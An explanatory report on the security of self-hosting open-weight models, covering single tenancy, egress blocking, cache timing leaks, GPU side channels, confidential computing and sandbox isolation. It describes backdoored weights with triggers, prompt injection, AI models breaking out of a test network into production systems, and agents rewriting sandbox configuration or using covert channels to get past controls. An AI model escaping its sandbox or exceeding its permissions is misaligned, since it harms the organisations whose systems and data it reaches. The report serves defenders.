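# Containing self-hosted open-weight models in the enterprise: what single tenancy and blocked egress do and do not protect against

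## What does an enterprise contain when it hosts an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, are available for anyone to download and run. The download seldom includes the training data or the training code. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) adds that some licences limit commercial use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. An enterprise that downloads such a model therefore cannot inspect how it was made.

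Self-hosting means running the model on infrastructure that the enterprise administers itself, whether it owns or rents it. The usual alternative is to send each request over the internet to a provider that runs the model. Enterprises that self-host for secrecy tend to add two boundaries. One is single tenancy, which reserves the hardware or the service instance for one customer. The other is a block on egress, the network traffic that leaves a system.

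Cohere's October 2026 post *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes the belief behind self-hosting: with the weights on the company's own servers, "our data can't leave the building". Cohere, which sells models that compete with Qwen, rejects this belief after watching one of Alibaba's Qwen models try to upload a file from a sealed test environment. The belief is right about the weights themselves, but much less reliable about the software an enterprise has to install to run them.

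### Why enterprises self-host, and how many do

Confidentiality is the most commonly cited reason for self-hosting. Coding assistants and internal chatbots take in source code, customer records and draft contracts, and a company that sends these to an outside provider depends on that provider's terms. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, writes that some cheap services reserve the right to train on customer data, others promise to keep nothing, and many promise not to train on the data but keep it for some days. Morgan has an interest in the issue because he runs Ollama, which makes software for running open models locally, but the range he describes is broadly accurate. Daftari (2026), in *The push for AI sovereignty*, adds the risk that an employee pastes a customer proposal into a public tool without knowing where the text goes.

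Regulation also favours self-hosting, though only in some respects. A bank or hospital may have to show which country its data stays in, which is easier with its own servers. Technical Review Middle East's *On-premises AI infrastructure surges amid sovereignty concerns* reports research by Schneider Electric, which sells data-centre equipment, and the analyst firm Omdia, in which 55 percent of enterprises chose on-premises AI infrastructure for sovereignty, privacy and compliance. But Mozilla lists compliance among the areas where closed models still lead, because their vendors include security certifications and health-data terms. A self-hosting enterprise has to produce that evidence itself. In the survey behind Mozilla's report, 26 percent of developers named security, privacy or compliance concerns as a challenge with open models.

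Low token prices are a good argument for using open-weight models, but a weaker one for an enterprise hosting them alone. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, relays average prices from the venture firm Menlo Ventures of $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. But per-token prices are what hosting services charge, and those services share their machines among many customers. An enterprise with its own graphics processors pays for them even when they are idle. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81 percent of enterprises running AI in production said the processors they use sit idle at least half the time.

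The remaining motive is independence from a vendor. Nolan (2026) mentions in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds. Nobody can remotely switch off a model whose weights a company already holds. The company can also retrain the model, as Thomson Reuters did when it adapted a Qwen model for document review, which it had previously done with Anthropic's Claude.

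Use of open models has grown fast. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts them at 19 percent of enterprise usage, up from 11 percent a year earlier, but only 4 percent of spending. The report draws on a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that the open-weight share of tokens among customers of the data platform Databricks rose from 7.3 percent in July 2026 to 30.9 percent in November. Gillin reports that the share on the gateway of the web-hosting firm Vercel rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August. The figures probably differ mainly because the customers do.

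None of these figures measures self-hosting. Databricks measures traffic to models that it hosts for its customers, and Menlo's share doesn't distinguish models by where they run. Direct evidence is thin. VentureBeat asked enterprises that planned a new AI computing platform which ones they were considering. Of the 62 that named any, 8 percent (about five firms) mentioned a processor cluster on their own premises or in rented data-centre space, and 5 percent (about three) mentioned a self-managed open-source stack. Morgan reports Ollama on desktops at 85 percent of Fortune 500 companies, but that could mean only one engineer at each company has it on a laptop. Most enterprises that use open-weight models probably pay another company to host them, and a minority of unknown size runs them itself. Some may not know which group they belong to, since 27 percent of those who answered in VentureBeat's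 survey could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

Chinese developers supply many of the available open-weight models. Cohere says Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, in the year before March 2026. The report it cites, Hugging Face (2026), was published on 17 March and gives the same figure for "the past year", although its chart seems to cover calendar year 2025. The figure counts downloads by anyone, so it is weak evidence of what enterprises host. Hugging Face warns that automated systems inflate the counts for small models, while a company can download a large model once and serve it for a year. Two other measures also suggest that Chinese models have a large share. Lambert and Brand (2026) say Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025, and 岳 reports Menlo's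 estimate that Chinese models take 89 percent of what US enterprises spend on open models.

Market share is not evidence that a model is safe or unsafe. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) calls for assessing each exact file and the system it runs in, rather than treating a developer's country as a sign of a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour trained into the weights that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

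### One request, from the user to a tool and back

Suppose an analyst at a bank asks an internal assistant why card payments failed last Tuesday.

1. The analyst types the question into a web page. The browser opens a connection to the harness, the program around the model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and credentials.
2. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the question, the earlier conversation and a description of the available tools. It opens a connection to the model server, software such as vLLM or llama.cpp that loads the weights, takes in text and returns generated text.
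3. The model server cuts the prompt into tokens, turns them into numbers and runs them through the weights. Out comes a probability for every token that could follow. The server picks one, appends it and repeats the arithmetic until the text is complete, then returns the text on the connection that the harness opened.
4. The text contains a tool call, in this case a query on the payments database. At this point the query is only a string of characters. The harness reads it, applies whatever rules it has and executes it, ideally in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running tool calls. The harness, or the tool it starts, opens a connection to the database and logs in with credentials that the harness supplies.
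5. The harness adds the database rows to the prompt and calls the model server again. An agent, which is a model and its harness working through a task over many tool calls, may go round this loop dozens of times.
6. Once the generated text contains no further tool call, the harness passes it to the browser as the answer. If the answer includes the address of a remote image, the browser may open a connection to fetch it. Matsuoka lists such automatic loading among the ways data can leave.

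The browser, the harness, the model server and the tools can all open network connections, but the weights cannot. An operating system opens connections for running programs, and the weights are arrays of numbers that a program reads. They are used only to compute the probabilities in step 3. A model with hostile training can make a damaging tool call very likely, but it cannot carry out the call itself. Matsuoka states that a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that runs locally and in isolation cannot "phone home" on its own, whatever its weights encode.

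The model package an enterprise downloads can contain code as well as weights. Files in some formats, including Python's Pickle, can run code when a program loads them, and that code has the program's permissions, including any network access. Malicious code delivered this way is conventional malware, unrelated to what the model learned.

So "the model uploaded a file" means that the model server generated text describing an upload and a harness performed it. Matsuoka therefore analyses the model and harness together, and concludes that testing a checkpoint in a chat window cannot certify how the same checkpoint behaves inside a different harness.

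### Two boundaries, two questions

Single tenancy limits who shares the machine. The enterprise may own the server, rent a whole physical machine from a cloud provider, or rent a service instance that the provider reserves for it. Blocked egress restricts where the machine can send traffic, usually through a default-deny rule, which blocks all traffic except to destinations on an administrator's allowlist. The strictest option is an air gap, which leaves no network connection to the outside.

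Single tenancy and blocked egress can each exist without the other. A hospital could rent a whole server and give it an ordinary route to the internet. No other customer's programs would run on the same chips, but any tool on the server could still send a patient file to any address in the world. A second hospital could run the same model on a virtual machine, on a physical server shared with other customers, behind a rule that drops all outbound traffic. The file could not leave over the network, but other customers' programs would run on the same hardware. A supplier who offers a "private" deployment might mean either arrangement, so it is worth asking which.

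Both boundaries also leave inbound connections unrestricted. The enterprise decides separately who may connect to the model server and what the harness may do to the databases, repositories and mailboxes inside the boundary with it.

### Where harm can come from

Harm could come from the infrastructure that runs the model, through either the hosting provider, if there is one, or other tenants. The provider controls the hardware, the software that divides it among customers, and the staff who service it. Other tenants control only their own programs, but on a shared machine those programs may pick up information from timing or from data left in memory.

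An outsider who can reach the model server over the network may be able to cause harm without influencing the model, just by sending requests or exploiting an ordinary software flaw in the server.

Whoever made the weights could have trained something into them, and so could anyone who altered them later. The second group is large. Matsuoka includes people who fine-tune models, write adapters (small add-on sets of weights), merge models or quantise them (store the numbers less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines). On Hugging Face, the Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derivative models, and independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39 percent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 percent before 2022. An enterprise may therefore be running a file from someone it cannot identify.

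Another group is people who write text that the model reads. An email, web page, support ticket or code comment can carry a prompt injection, which is a set of hidden instructions that the model follows as if its user had given them. The attacker only has to get text into the prompt and doesn't need access to the server or the weights.

An employee already has access to the assistant. If the harness holds wider credentials than the employee, the assistant may fetch records that the employee could not open directly. Employees can also copy an answer and take it outside the company, which no firewall rule on the server will detect.

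A model can also cause harm by mistake, without any adversary. It can misread its task and delete the wrong folder, or send data to a convenient destination that happens to be public. Such errors can be large. Matsuoka recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test broke out of the test network and into Hugging Face's production systems. The models were pursuing the goal of the test, and neither a backdoor nor injected text was involved.

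A log entry that shows a file being sent to an unknown address could equally be the result of a backdoor, a prompt injection or an error. These causes need very different remedies. For example, replacing the weights doesn't remove a poisoned document, so the harness will retrieve it again.

### Five conditions for a leak

Matsuoka breaks the event that worries most self-hosting enterprises, a model-driven leak, into five conditions that must all hold:

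S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

A leak requires access to a secret (S), activation of a trigger (T), authority to propose or execute an action (A), an allowed egress path (E), and an adversary able to receive or decode the result (R). The formula joins these conditions with ∧, meaning "and", so a leak cannot occur if any one is missing. It does not give the probability of a leak.

An enterprise can use the same weights in two different ways. In the first, staff paste a document into a page and get back a plain-text summary, and the model has no tools, stored memory or credentials. In the second, the weights drive a coding agent that reads a repository, runs shell commands and installs software packages.

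| Condition | Chat-only summariser | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a secret | The pasted document | Source code, configuration files, stored credentials, perhaps memory of earlier sessions |
| Activated trigger | Something in the pasted text | Something in a file, ticket or tool result, or the presence of a particular tool |
| Authority to act | Writing the summary | Shell commands, file changes, commits |
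| Allowed path out | None of its own; a person may forward the summary | Package registries, code hosts and web search, unless a rule blocks them |
| Someone to receive | A reader of the forwarded summary who can decode it | Whoever controls or can read the destination |

The summariser can read secret data and, because its weights are the same, could encounter a trigger. But it has no authority to act and no way to send data out itself. Data can escape only if a person carries the text across the boundary, so Matsuoka expects the worst outcome to be manipulated text or disclosure through the user. Reviewing summaries before they leave the building addresses much of this risk.

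The coding agent can meet all five. Matsuoka lists a particular tool description or set of permissions among the possible triggers. A backdoor with such a trigger would stay inactive in every test of the summariser and activate in the agent. The agent's authority depends heavily on defaults that somebody else chose. Matsuoka gives the example of OpenClaw, an agent framework whose shell tool can create, edit or delete files wherever the host permits. According to OpenClaw's documentation, sandboxing is off by default.

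Of the five conditions, an enterprise's administrators control access, authority and the path out. They have less control over the trigger, which depends on weights that nobody can fully interpret and on text that strangers write, and they have no control over the receiver. Matsuoka makes a similar point about his wider model of attacks. He argues that it may never be possible to be fully sure that no hidden rule or trigger exists, whereas limits on authority set outside the model can be deterministic.

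The formula fits deliberate theft better than accidents. In a prompt injection, the malicious text is the trigger, so that condition is easily met. A plain error may involve no trigger and no adversary to receive the data. If an agent copies customer records to a public file-sharing site, a regulator would still consider it a leak, even if nobody was waiting for the records. For accidents, it is safer to count only the secret, the authority and the path.

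Blocked egress removes the path out for as long as the rule holds and the allowlist is short, but the agent can still damage what it can reach inside. Single tenancy affects none of the five conditions because it concerns a different threat, in which a provider or neighbour reads the machine's memory without needing a trigger, a tool call or help from the model.

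## What does single tenancy protect against?

Single tenancy protects an enterprise from its provider's other customers. How far that protection goes depends on what the provider reserves for it, which can range from a private copy of the model server to a whole computer.

### Degrees of sharing

On a shared API, many customers send their prompts to one model server. Each customer has their own account and key, but they all share the server's memory, caches, graphics processor (GPU) and host computer.

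A dedicated instance gives the customer its own copy of the model server. It runs either in a container, a packaged program that uses the host computer's operating-system kernel, or in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. The instance may not have a GPU to itself. *gKSM* (2026), a proposal for saving GPU memory, notes that Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud let customers run inference instances on shared pools of GPUs. Sharing makes sense because a model's weights occupy a card's memory all day while its computing units are mostly idle. Some cards can also be split in hardware. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), for example, gives each partition its own memory and computing units.

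A dedicated GPU keeps other customers' programs off the card, but other customers may be using other cards in the same computer. A dedicated host keeps them off the whole computer, although the provider's staff and management software can still reach it. An enterprise can remove the provider's access only by owning and administering the hardware itself.

| Arrangement | What the customer has to itself | What it still shares |
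|---|---|---|
| Shared API | An account and a key | Model server, caches, GPU, computer, operator |
| Dedicated instance | A copy of the model server | Often the GPU; the computer and the operator |
| Dedicated GPU | The graphics card as well | The computer's main processor, memory, and kernel or hypervisor (the software that divides it into virtual machines); the operator |
| Dedicated host | The whole computer | The operator's staff, network and management software |
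| Owned hardware | The whole computer and the people who run it | Nothing with other customers, though its own departments share it |

A supplier could honestly describe any of the three middle rows as single tenancy.

### Response times on a shared server

Before a model can produce its first word, the model server has to process the whole prompt. For every token, it computes intermediate numbers called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. These numbers depend only on the text so far, so they are the same for two prompts up to the point where the prompts diverge. With prefix caching, the server stores these numbers and reuses them whenever a new prompt begins the same way.

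Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, sets out how servers such as vLLM find a match. They cut the prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and label each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data:

h₀ = H(tokens of block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j)

Each hash includes the one before it, so a match at block j means the two prompts are identical up to the end of that block. The formula doesn't include the sender, so one customer's request can match a block that another customer's request created, and the answer then starts sooner. Addagada measured the delay before the first word, first without the prompt's opening in the cache and then with it. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, did the same for four open-weight models on llama.cpp.

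| Source | Model and setting | Not in cache (ms) | In cache (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addagada | Qwen2.5-7B, vLLM on an NVIDIA A100, 2,119-token opening | 149.6 | 32.8 |
| Addagada | Same, 1,447-token opening | 104.1 | 38.7 |
| Addagada | Qwen2.5-3B, llama.cpp on an Apple M4, 781-token opening | 1,861 | 173 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 1,150 | 47 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 2,998 | 318 |
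| Ibrahim and colleagues | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 980 | 35 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 786 | 20 |

These gaps are large enough to measure over the internet. Ibrahim and colleagues separated cached from uncached requests perfectly over a connection with an average round trip of 78.4 ms, using samples of 50 each per model. Separation got worse only when they simulated severe congestion. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the leak is clearer with larger models and harder to detect on a busy server, because requests queue behind one another. Shorter shared openings also leak less, as Addagada's second row shows.

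A neighbour who times a request learns whether somebody has recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Recovering free text this way is infeasible on a current vLLM server, because the neighbour would have to guess 16 tokens at once, out of about 10⁸³ possibilities. But companies often build prompts from templates. If a bank's assistant always asks for the transactions of a numbered account, the account number is the only unknown, and the neighbour can check one number with a single request. The neighbour can then learn whom the bank has been looking into without reading any prompts. Addagada cites an earlier attack on templated medical prompts that recovered the disease in 62 percent of cases under realistic time limits, but symptom descriptions in only 13.5 percent.

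A dedicated instance has its own cache, so even the loosest form of single tenancy removes this leak between customers. Researchers are also working on defences for providers that want to keep sharing. One recent design, *Mirage* (2026), isolates each tenant's cache.

### Leaks through the card and its software

Customers with separate model servers may still run them on the same GPU. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that some GPUs did not clear a small, fast area called local memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT running a model with seven billion parameters, about 181 MB leaked per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. AMD responded with a new operating mode. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* says this mode prevents programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between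 them, which in effect gives the card one tenant at a time.

Hardware partitions separate tenants better, though not completely. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, ran a spy program in one MIG partition of an NVIDIA GH200 and a victim in another. The partitions share a driver and a set of counters that track which pages of main memory the GPU uses most, so that the driver can move those pages closer to the GPU. By timing the moves, the spy could identify the victim's workload, including which language model it was running, with about 90 percent accuracy. It could also estimate how much text the model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but it could not read the text. NVIDIA replied that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its high-speed interconnect. Nazaraliyev and colleagues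 object that the attack does not need a shared NVLink. Their objection seems correct, but NVIDIA is probably right that the leak is not serious for most enterprises, since the length of a prompt is rarely a secret.

Sharing a card can also lead to wrong answers. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) considers a tenant who uses Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by rapidly accessing the cells beside them, to flip a single bit in a prompt opening that vLLM has cached. The attacker wants the model to give an incorrect answer that reads normally. The attack requires a card with GDDR6 memory, no hardware partitions and no working error correction, and cloud providers offer NVIDIA's RTX A6000 and A4000 in that state. Switching on error correction may not be enough. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack from August that overcame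 it and then took control of the host.

Ordinary software flaws are probably the greater danger. *NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes one in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the GPU. A malicious container could gain full control of the host, then read or alter the data and models of every other customer on it. Wiz reported the flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. Toolkit version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw. Wiz had disclosed a similar one in the same toolkit a year earlier. It advises against relying on containers alone to separate tenants and recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

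Virtual machines fail less often, but they do fail. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported a kernel flaw that let a virtual machine read its host's memory in Vercel's live sandboxes. Researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests.

On 6 December, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud disclosed an intrusion. According to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), attackers used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to break into containers and a hypervisor in the company's Gwangju region, where they installed malware. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞* (2026) also mentions traces of outside communication from some customers' virtual servers on that hypervisor. NHN Cloud has not confirmed any theft of personal data or named the flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性*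 (2026) counts 114 flaws that NVIDIA had disclosed on 30 September in its drivers and in the software that divides a GPU among virtual machines. Nobody has said publicly whether the attackers used any of them.

A dedicated host prevents attackers from getting in through another customer's container or virtual machine on the same hardware. But the customer still depends on the provider's management tools, and NHN Cloud had to disable the interface of one such tool after it was compromised.

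### What the operator can read

Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and on the network, but the data must normally be decrypted before the processor can work on it. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that a prompt sits unencrypted in memory during processing, where the host's operating system, the hypervisor and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it. Cohere's *Security Model* likewise warns that an infrastructure provider can ordinarily read anything in host memory.

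A provider's administrators have as much power over a rented dedicated host as over a shared one. The customer relies on the provider's contract, its vetting of staff and its ability to keep intruders out of its own systems. On owned hardware, the enterprise's administrators have the same power. They are easier to supervise but can still abuse it.

### Departments as one another's tenants

An enterprise with its own server usually lets many employees use it. The model server treats the legal and sales departments as two clients, much as a shared API treats two companies, so all the caching measurements above apply between them. If the personnel department's assistant fills an employee's name into a fixed template, a colleague on the same server could tell from the response time whether somebody had recently asked about that person.

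Ibrahim and colleagues found a more direct leak in llama.cpp. The server has an optional feature that saves conversations so that users can resume them. A client needed a valid key to restore a conversation, but the server did not check that the conversation belonged to that client. One client restored another's conversation in all 200 trials. When the researchers then asked the model to continue the conversation, it repeated the other user's secret in 126 trials. The rate varied widely by model, from 50 out of 50 for Gemma and Qwen to 1 out of 50 for Phi-4. Choosing a model that repeats secrets less often does not fix the leak, because the server has already given the client access to the conversation. Enterprises should leave the feature off, or put software in front of the server that checks ownership.

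Prompts also stay in the server's memory after the answer is complete. After twelve users had taken turns on one llama.cpp server, the researchers could recover 110 copies of prompts from eleven of them. Their patched version, which overwrites some of the memory after use, reduced the number of copies to 78 but still left text from the same eleven users. Recovering the prompts requires running another program on the machine under the same operating-system account, so an employee who only has access to a web page cannot do it. The model server should therefore have its own account and run on a machine with no unrelated software. After the server process ended, the researchers found no traces in the memory regions they examined. Restarting the server between sensitive jobs is therefore an easy precaution, though it does not prove that the prompts have been erased.

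Log files keep prompts for longer. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, wrote prompts to a plain-text log by default, and the researchers could still read them days later. Turning off one setting stopped the logging.

#### Separate caches

The simplest defence is to run a separate model server for each department that handles secrets, at the price of loading the weights several times. A cheaper option is to keep one server and divide its cache. Addagada recommends mixing a secret value for each user, known as a salt, into the first hash:

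h₀ = H(σ ‖ tokens of block 0)

Here σ is the user's salt and ‖ is concatenation. Each hash feeds into the next, so the salt changes all of them, and one user's prompts no longer match blocks that another user's prompts created. vLLM supports this with its `cache_salt` setting. The model server usually cannot identify the employee behind a request, so the harness or a gateway has to supply the salt after the employee logs in.

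In Addagada's simulation the salt reduced the success of three known attacks to zero. Addagada acknowledges that this figure follows from how the simulation works. The stronger argument for the defence is that nobody can practically produce a matching hash without the salt. Adding the salt takes about a microsecond. The main drawback is that the server must process the company's standing instructions once for every user instead of once for everybody. One salt per department is a reasonable compromise where colleagues already see each other's work. Addagada also proposes adding the salt only where prompts begin to differ, and estimates by extrapolation that this would preserve 93 percent of the time saved by caching when the shared opening is 2,000 tokens long. vLLM does not yet offer this option.

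Salting does not work for a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer whenever a new question is similar enough in meaning to an earlier one. Because the cache does not require an exact match, the enterprise has to give each user or group a separate index.

#### Documents that only some employees may read

Many internal assistants search company files and paste the relevant passages into the prompt. If the harness searches with a single account that has broad access, a junior employee's question can pull a board paper into the prompt. Telling the model to keep the paper confidential is a weak safeguard, because the model already has the text and the employee can ask about it in many ways. The harness should search with the permissions of the person asking and drop any forbidden passage before it builds the prompt. It should check those permissions when the person asks, because they may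 have changed jobs since the company built its search index.

A semantic cache can bypass document permission checks. Suppose a director asks about a planned acquisition and the cache stores the answer. A junior employee who asks a similar question could then receive that answer without a search, and so without a permission check. The cache therefore needs the same access rules as the documents behind its answers.

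### Confidential computing and attestation

None of these measures stops the operator of a rented machine from reading its memory, but confidential computing is meant to. The processor encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory with keys that it generates and never releases. An operator who copies the memory therefore gets only ciphertext, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains.

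Cohere's Model Vault, a recent commercial example, was introduced in January as a managed service without shared infrastructure, and added confidential computing on 16 September (Cohere, 2026). Because Cohere runs the machines, Model Vault is an alternative to self-hosting. But Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview* lists open models such as Qwen and Gemma among those it supports, and enterprises can also get the same processors for machines they administer themselves. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* applies the same principle to self-managed systems: the platform operator should never have access to unencrypted weights or decrypted memory.

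In Model Vault, the customer's software encrypts each prompt with a key that comes from inside the protected virtual machine. The prompt stays encrypted as it passes through Cohere's load balancer and the host computer. An Intel or AMD processor decrypts it inside the protected virtual machine and sends it over an encrypted link to an NVIDIA GPU, which runs in its own confidential mode. The answer returns the same way.

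A dishonest operator could set up an ordinary virtual machine and merely claim that it was a protected one. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what is running, lets the customer check:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes fingerprints of the firmware, code and configuration.
2. The hardware signs them with a key rooted in a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed evidence also covers the encryption key of the virtual machine, so nobody can attach it to a different one.
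3. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with approved values. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that on AMD hardware the customer's own copy of Cohere's connection software does this, while on Intel hardware a service called Intel Trust Authority does it and issues a token.
4. The customer's software sends the prompt only if the result is good.

Kerner found it unclear whether this check happens once at startup or for every request. Cohere's documentation describes something in between for Intel hardware, where tokens are valid for a few minutes and the system renews them periodically.

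Attestation identifies the software that is running but does not show whether it is safe. If the approved server software logged every prompt, the attestation evidence would still be valid. Customers therefore need to be able to inspect the code. Cohere describes its container images as open source, but concedes that some firmware from the hardware makers and cloud platforms is closed. It also lists risks that remain even when the system works as intended, including timing leaks, exposure of the size and timing of messages, and the operator's ability to switch the machine off.

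Memory encryption also does not limit what the model can do. If an agent in a protected virtual machine emails a customer list to the wrong address, the harness sends the list just as it would from an unprotected machine.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the confidential-computing features of current Intel and AMD processors. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a cheap, simple attack that takes about three minutes. The attacker must have compromised the operating system's kernel and must place a small device between a memory module and its motherboard slot. The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic. The same data produces the same ciphertext under the same conditions, so an observer can gradually build a dictionary that matches ciphertext to data.

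With this method the researchers could extract signing keys, including those used for attestation. An attacker could use these keys to forge an attestation and convince a customer that a machine is protected when it is not. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's protected virtual machine. Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5.

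Neither manufacturer has promised a fix. Intel (2025) said it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD said it has no plans to provide mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. The researchers suggested software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. When they published, there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

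These replies are defensible for a bank that keeps its servers in its own locked room, but less satisfying for one that rents them, because a cloud provider has physical access to the memory and controls the host's kernel. Confidential computing is supposed to exclude that provider. Cohere's list of remaining risks mentions "deep physical access", such as invasive chip probing, but using a device that fits into a memory slot requires much less than that.

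*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a newer attack that needs only software, not physical access, to extract the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Anyone who holds that secret can derive the keys that sign a chip's attestation reports, and so make a compromised machine appear fully up to date. The finding concerns one older generation, so an enterprise that buys confidential computing on AMD hardware should ask which generation it will get and refuse Milan for its most sensitive work.

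Confidential computing is still worth having on rented machines, where any administrator with access to the host could otherwise read prompts remotely. If the hardware has no known software attack, an insider has to go to the server and open it to read them.

### Effect on the five leak conditions

Single tenancy affects only two of Matsuoka's five conditions for a model-driven leak, the path out and the receiver, and only in one unusual case. In the *PAGE404* experiments, two cooperating programs in separate partitions of a GPU used the shared counters to exchange data at about 8,500 bits per second, or roughly a megabyte every 16 minutes. A program on a server with no outbound network connection could in principle pass data this way to a neighbouring tenant that has one, and no firewall would log the transfer. Reserving the whole machine closes that route but not the usual one, the enterprise's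 own network connection.

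## How is outbound traffic blocked, and how does the block fail?

Administrators can block an enterprise's outbound traffic in several ways, from unplugging a cable to filtering each web request. The block can fail because of an attack, but configuration mistakes are also a common cause, and some produce no error message.

### Separate rules for the model server and the tools

Once the weights are on its disk, a model server doesn't need to open any connections. A firewall can refuse every connection the server tries to open, while still letting the harness connect to the server and receive replies. When the harness and server run on the same machine, *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can* (Bartlett, 2026) recommends limiting the server to loopback, the internal address a machine uses to reach itself, or to a Unix socket, a file through which local programs exchange data.

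Tools often need network connections. The bank's assistant has to query a payments database, and a coding agent may have to install packages. If the tools and the model server share the same network rules, any connection allowed for the tools is also allowed for the model server and for any malicious code that arrived in the model package.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs its harness in a trusted process with open network access and runs tool calls in a sandbox, according to its *Sandbox Network Isolation*. By default, the sandbox can reach only the cluster's name resolver and its own companion containers. The trusted process makes all calls to the model, so the sandbox holds neither an API key nor the address of the model gateway.

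This division covers only the work done in the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* documents Inspect, the institute's open-source toolkit for testing models. A tool's own code runs in Inspect's main evaluation process, and the sandbox runs only the commands that the tool sends it. Cutting off the sandbox's network access therefore has no effect on a web-search tool, which never uses the sandbox. *Your AI Agent Has an Unsupervised Internet Connection* describes the same gap with tool servers, which often run as separate processes or on separate machines. If a team restricts only the agent's process, these servers can still open unrestricted connections on the agent's behalf, so each process that can open a connection needs its own rule.

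### Six ways to block egress

The methods run from strongest to weakest. An enterprise can use different ones for different processes.

| Method | What enforces it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | The absence of any cable or radio link | Anyone who can plug one in |
| No network interface | The host's kernel or hypervisor | The host's administrator, whoever writes the sandbox's configuration, or a program that breaks out onto the host |
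| Isolated container network | The absence of a route to the outside | The same people and programs, or a neighbouring container that has a second connection |
| Host firewall | Rules in an operating system's kernel | Anyone with administrator rights on that system |
| Cloud network rules | The provider's network | The customer's cloud administrators, anyone with their credentials, or the provider |
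| Allowlist proxy | The proxy, plus a stronger block that forces traffic through it | Whoever can edit the allowlist or remove the block behind it |

No software setting can connect an air-gapped server to the internet, but someone has to bring in everything the server needs by hand. Inspect has an option for such machines that makes it look for container images on the local disk instead of building them. Some installations of Inspect also download extra programs the first time a tool needs them, so an administrator has to fetch those in advance. Security updates also have to be brought in by hand, which is slow, so known flaws stay unpatched for longer.

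Removing the network interface is almost as strong and much more convenient. Linux can give a process its own copy of the network system, called a network namespace, and a process whose copy has no outside link cannot connect to anything. Docker, the most common container software, does this when a container's network mode is set to "none". METR can also run a sandbox in a virtual machine that has no network card. The harness still sends commands and collects results through the container software's control channel, which network rules do not cover. A sandbox with no network interface therefore still passes text to the harness, which may have a network connection.

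An agent may be able to undo this kind of block if it can access the sandbox's configuration. The UK AI Security Institute warns that an agent with write access to a folder on the host could rewrite the configuration file and give later runs more privileges. Inspect therefore rejects writable host folders unless the user overrides the check. Docker warns against giving a container the host's Docker socket, the connection used to control Docker. An agent with that socket could start a second container with full network access.

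An isolated container network lets several containers exchange data but has no route beyond them. The documentation for tsk-ai, a tool that runs coding agents in containers, favours this over firewall rules. Even root, the account with full administrator rights, cannot add a route out from inside the container. A mistake in the setup also tends to leave the agent with no connection rather than a full one. In METR's usual Kubernetes setup, however, giving one container in a sandbox internet access also gives it to every other container there, except those with no network at all. METR's software rejects a configuration that would put one container online and another on an internal network only, because it could not keep the second one offline.

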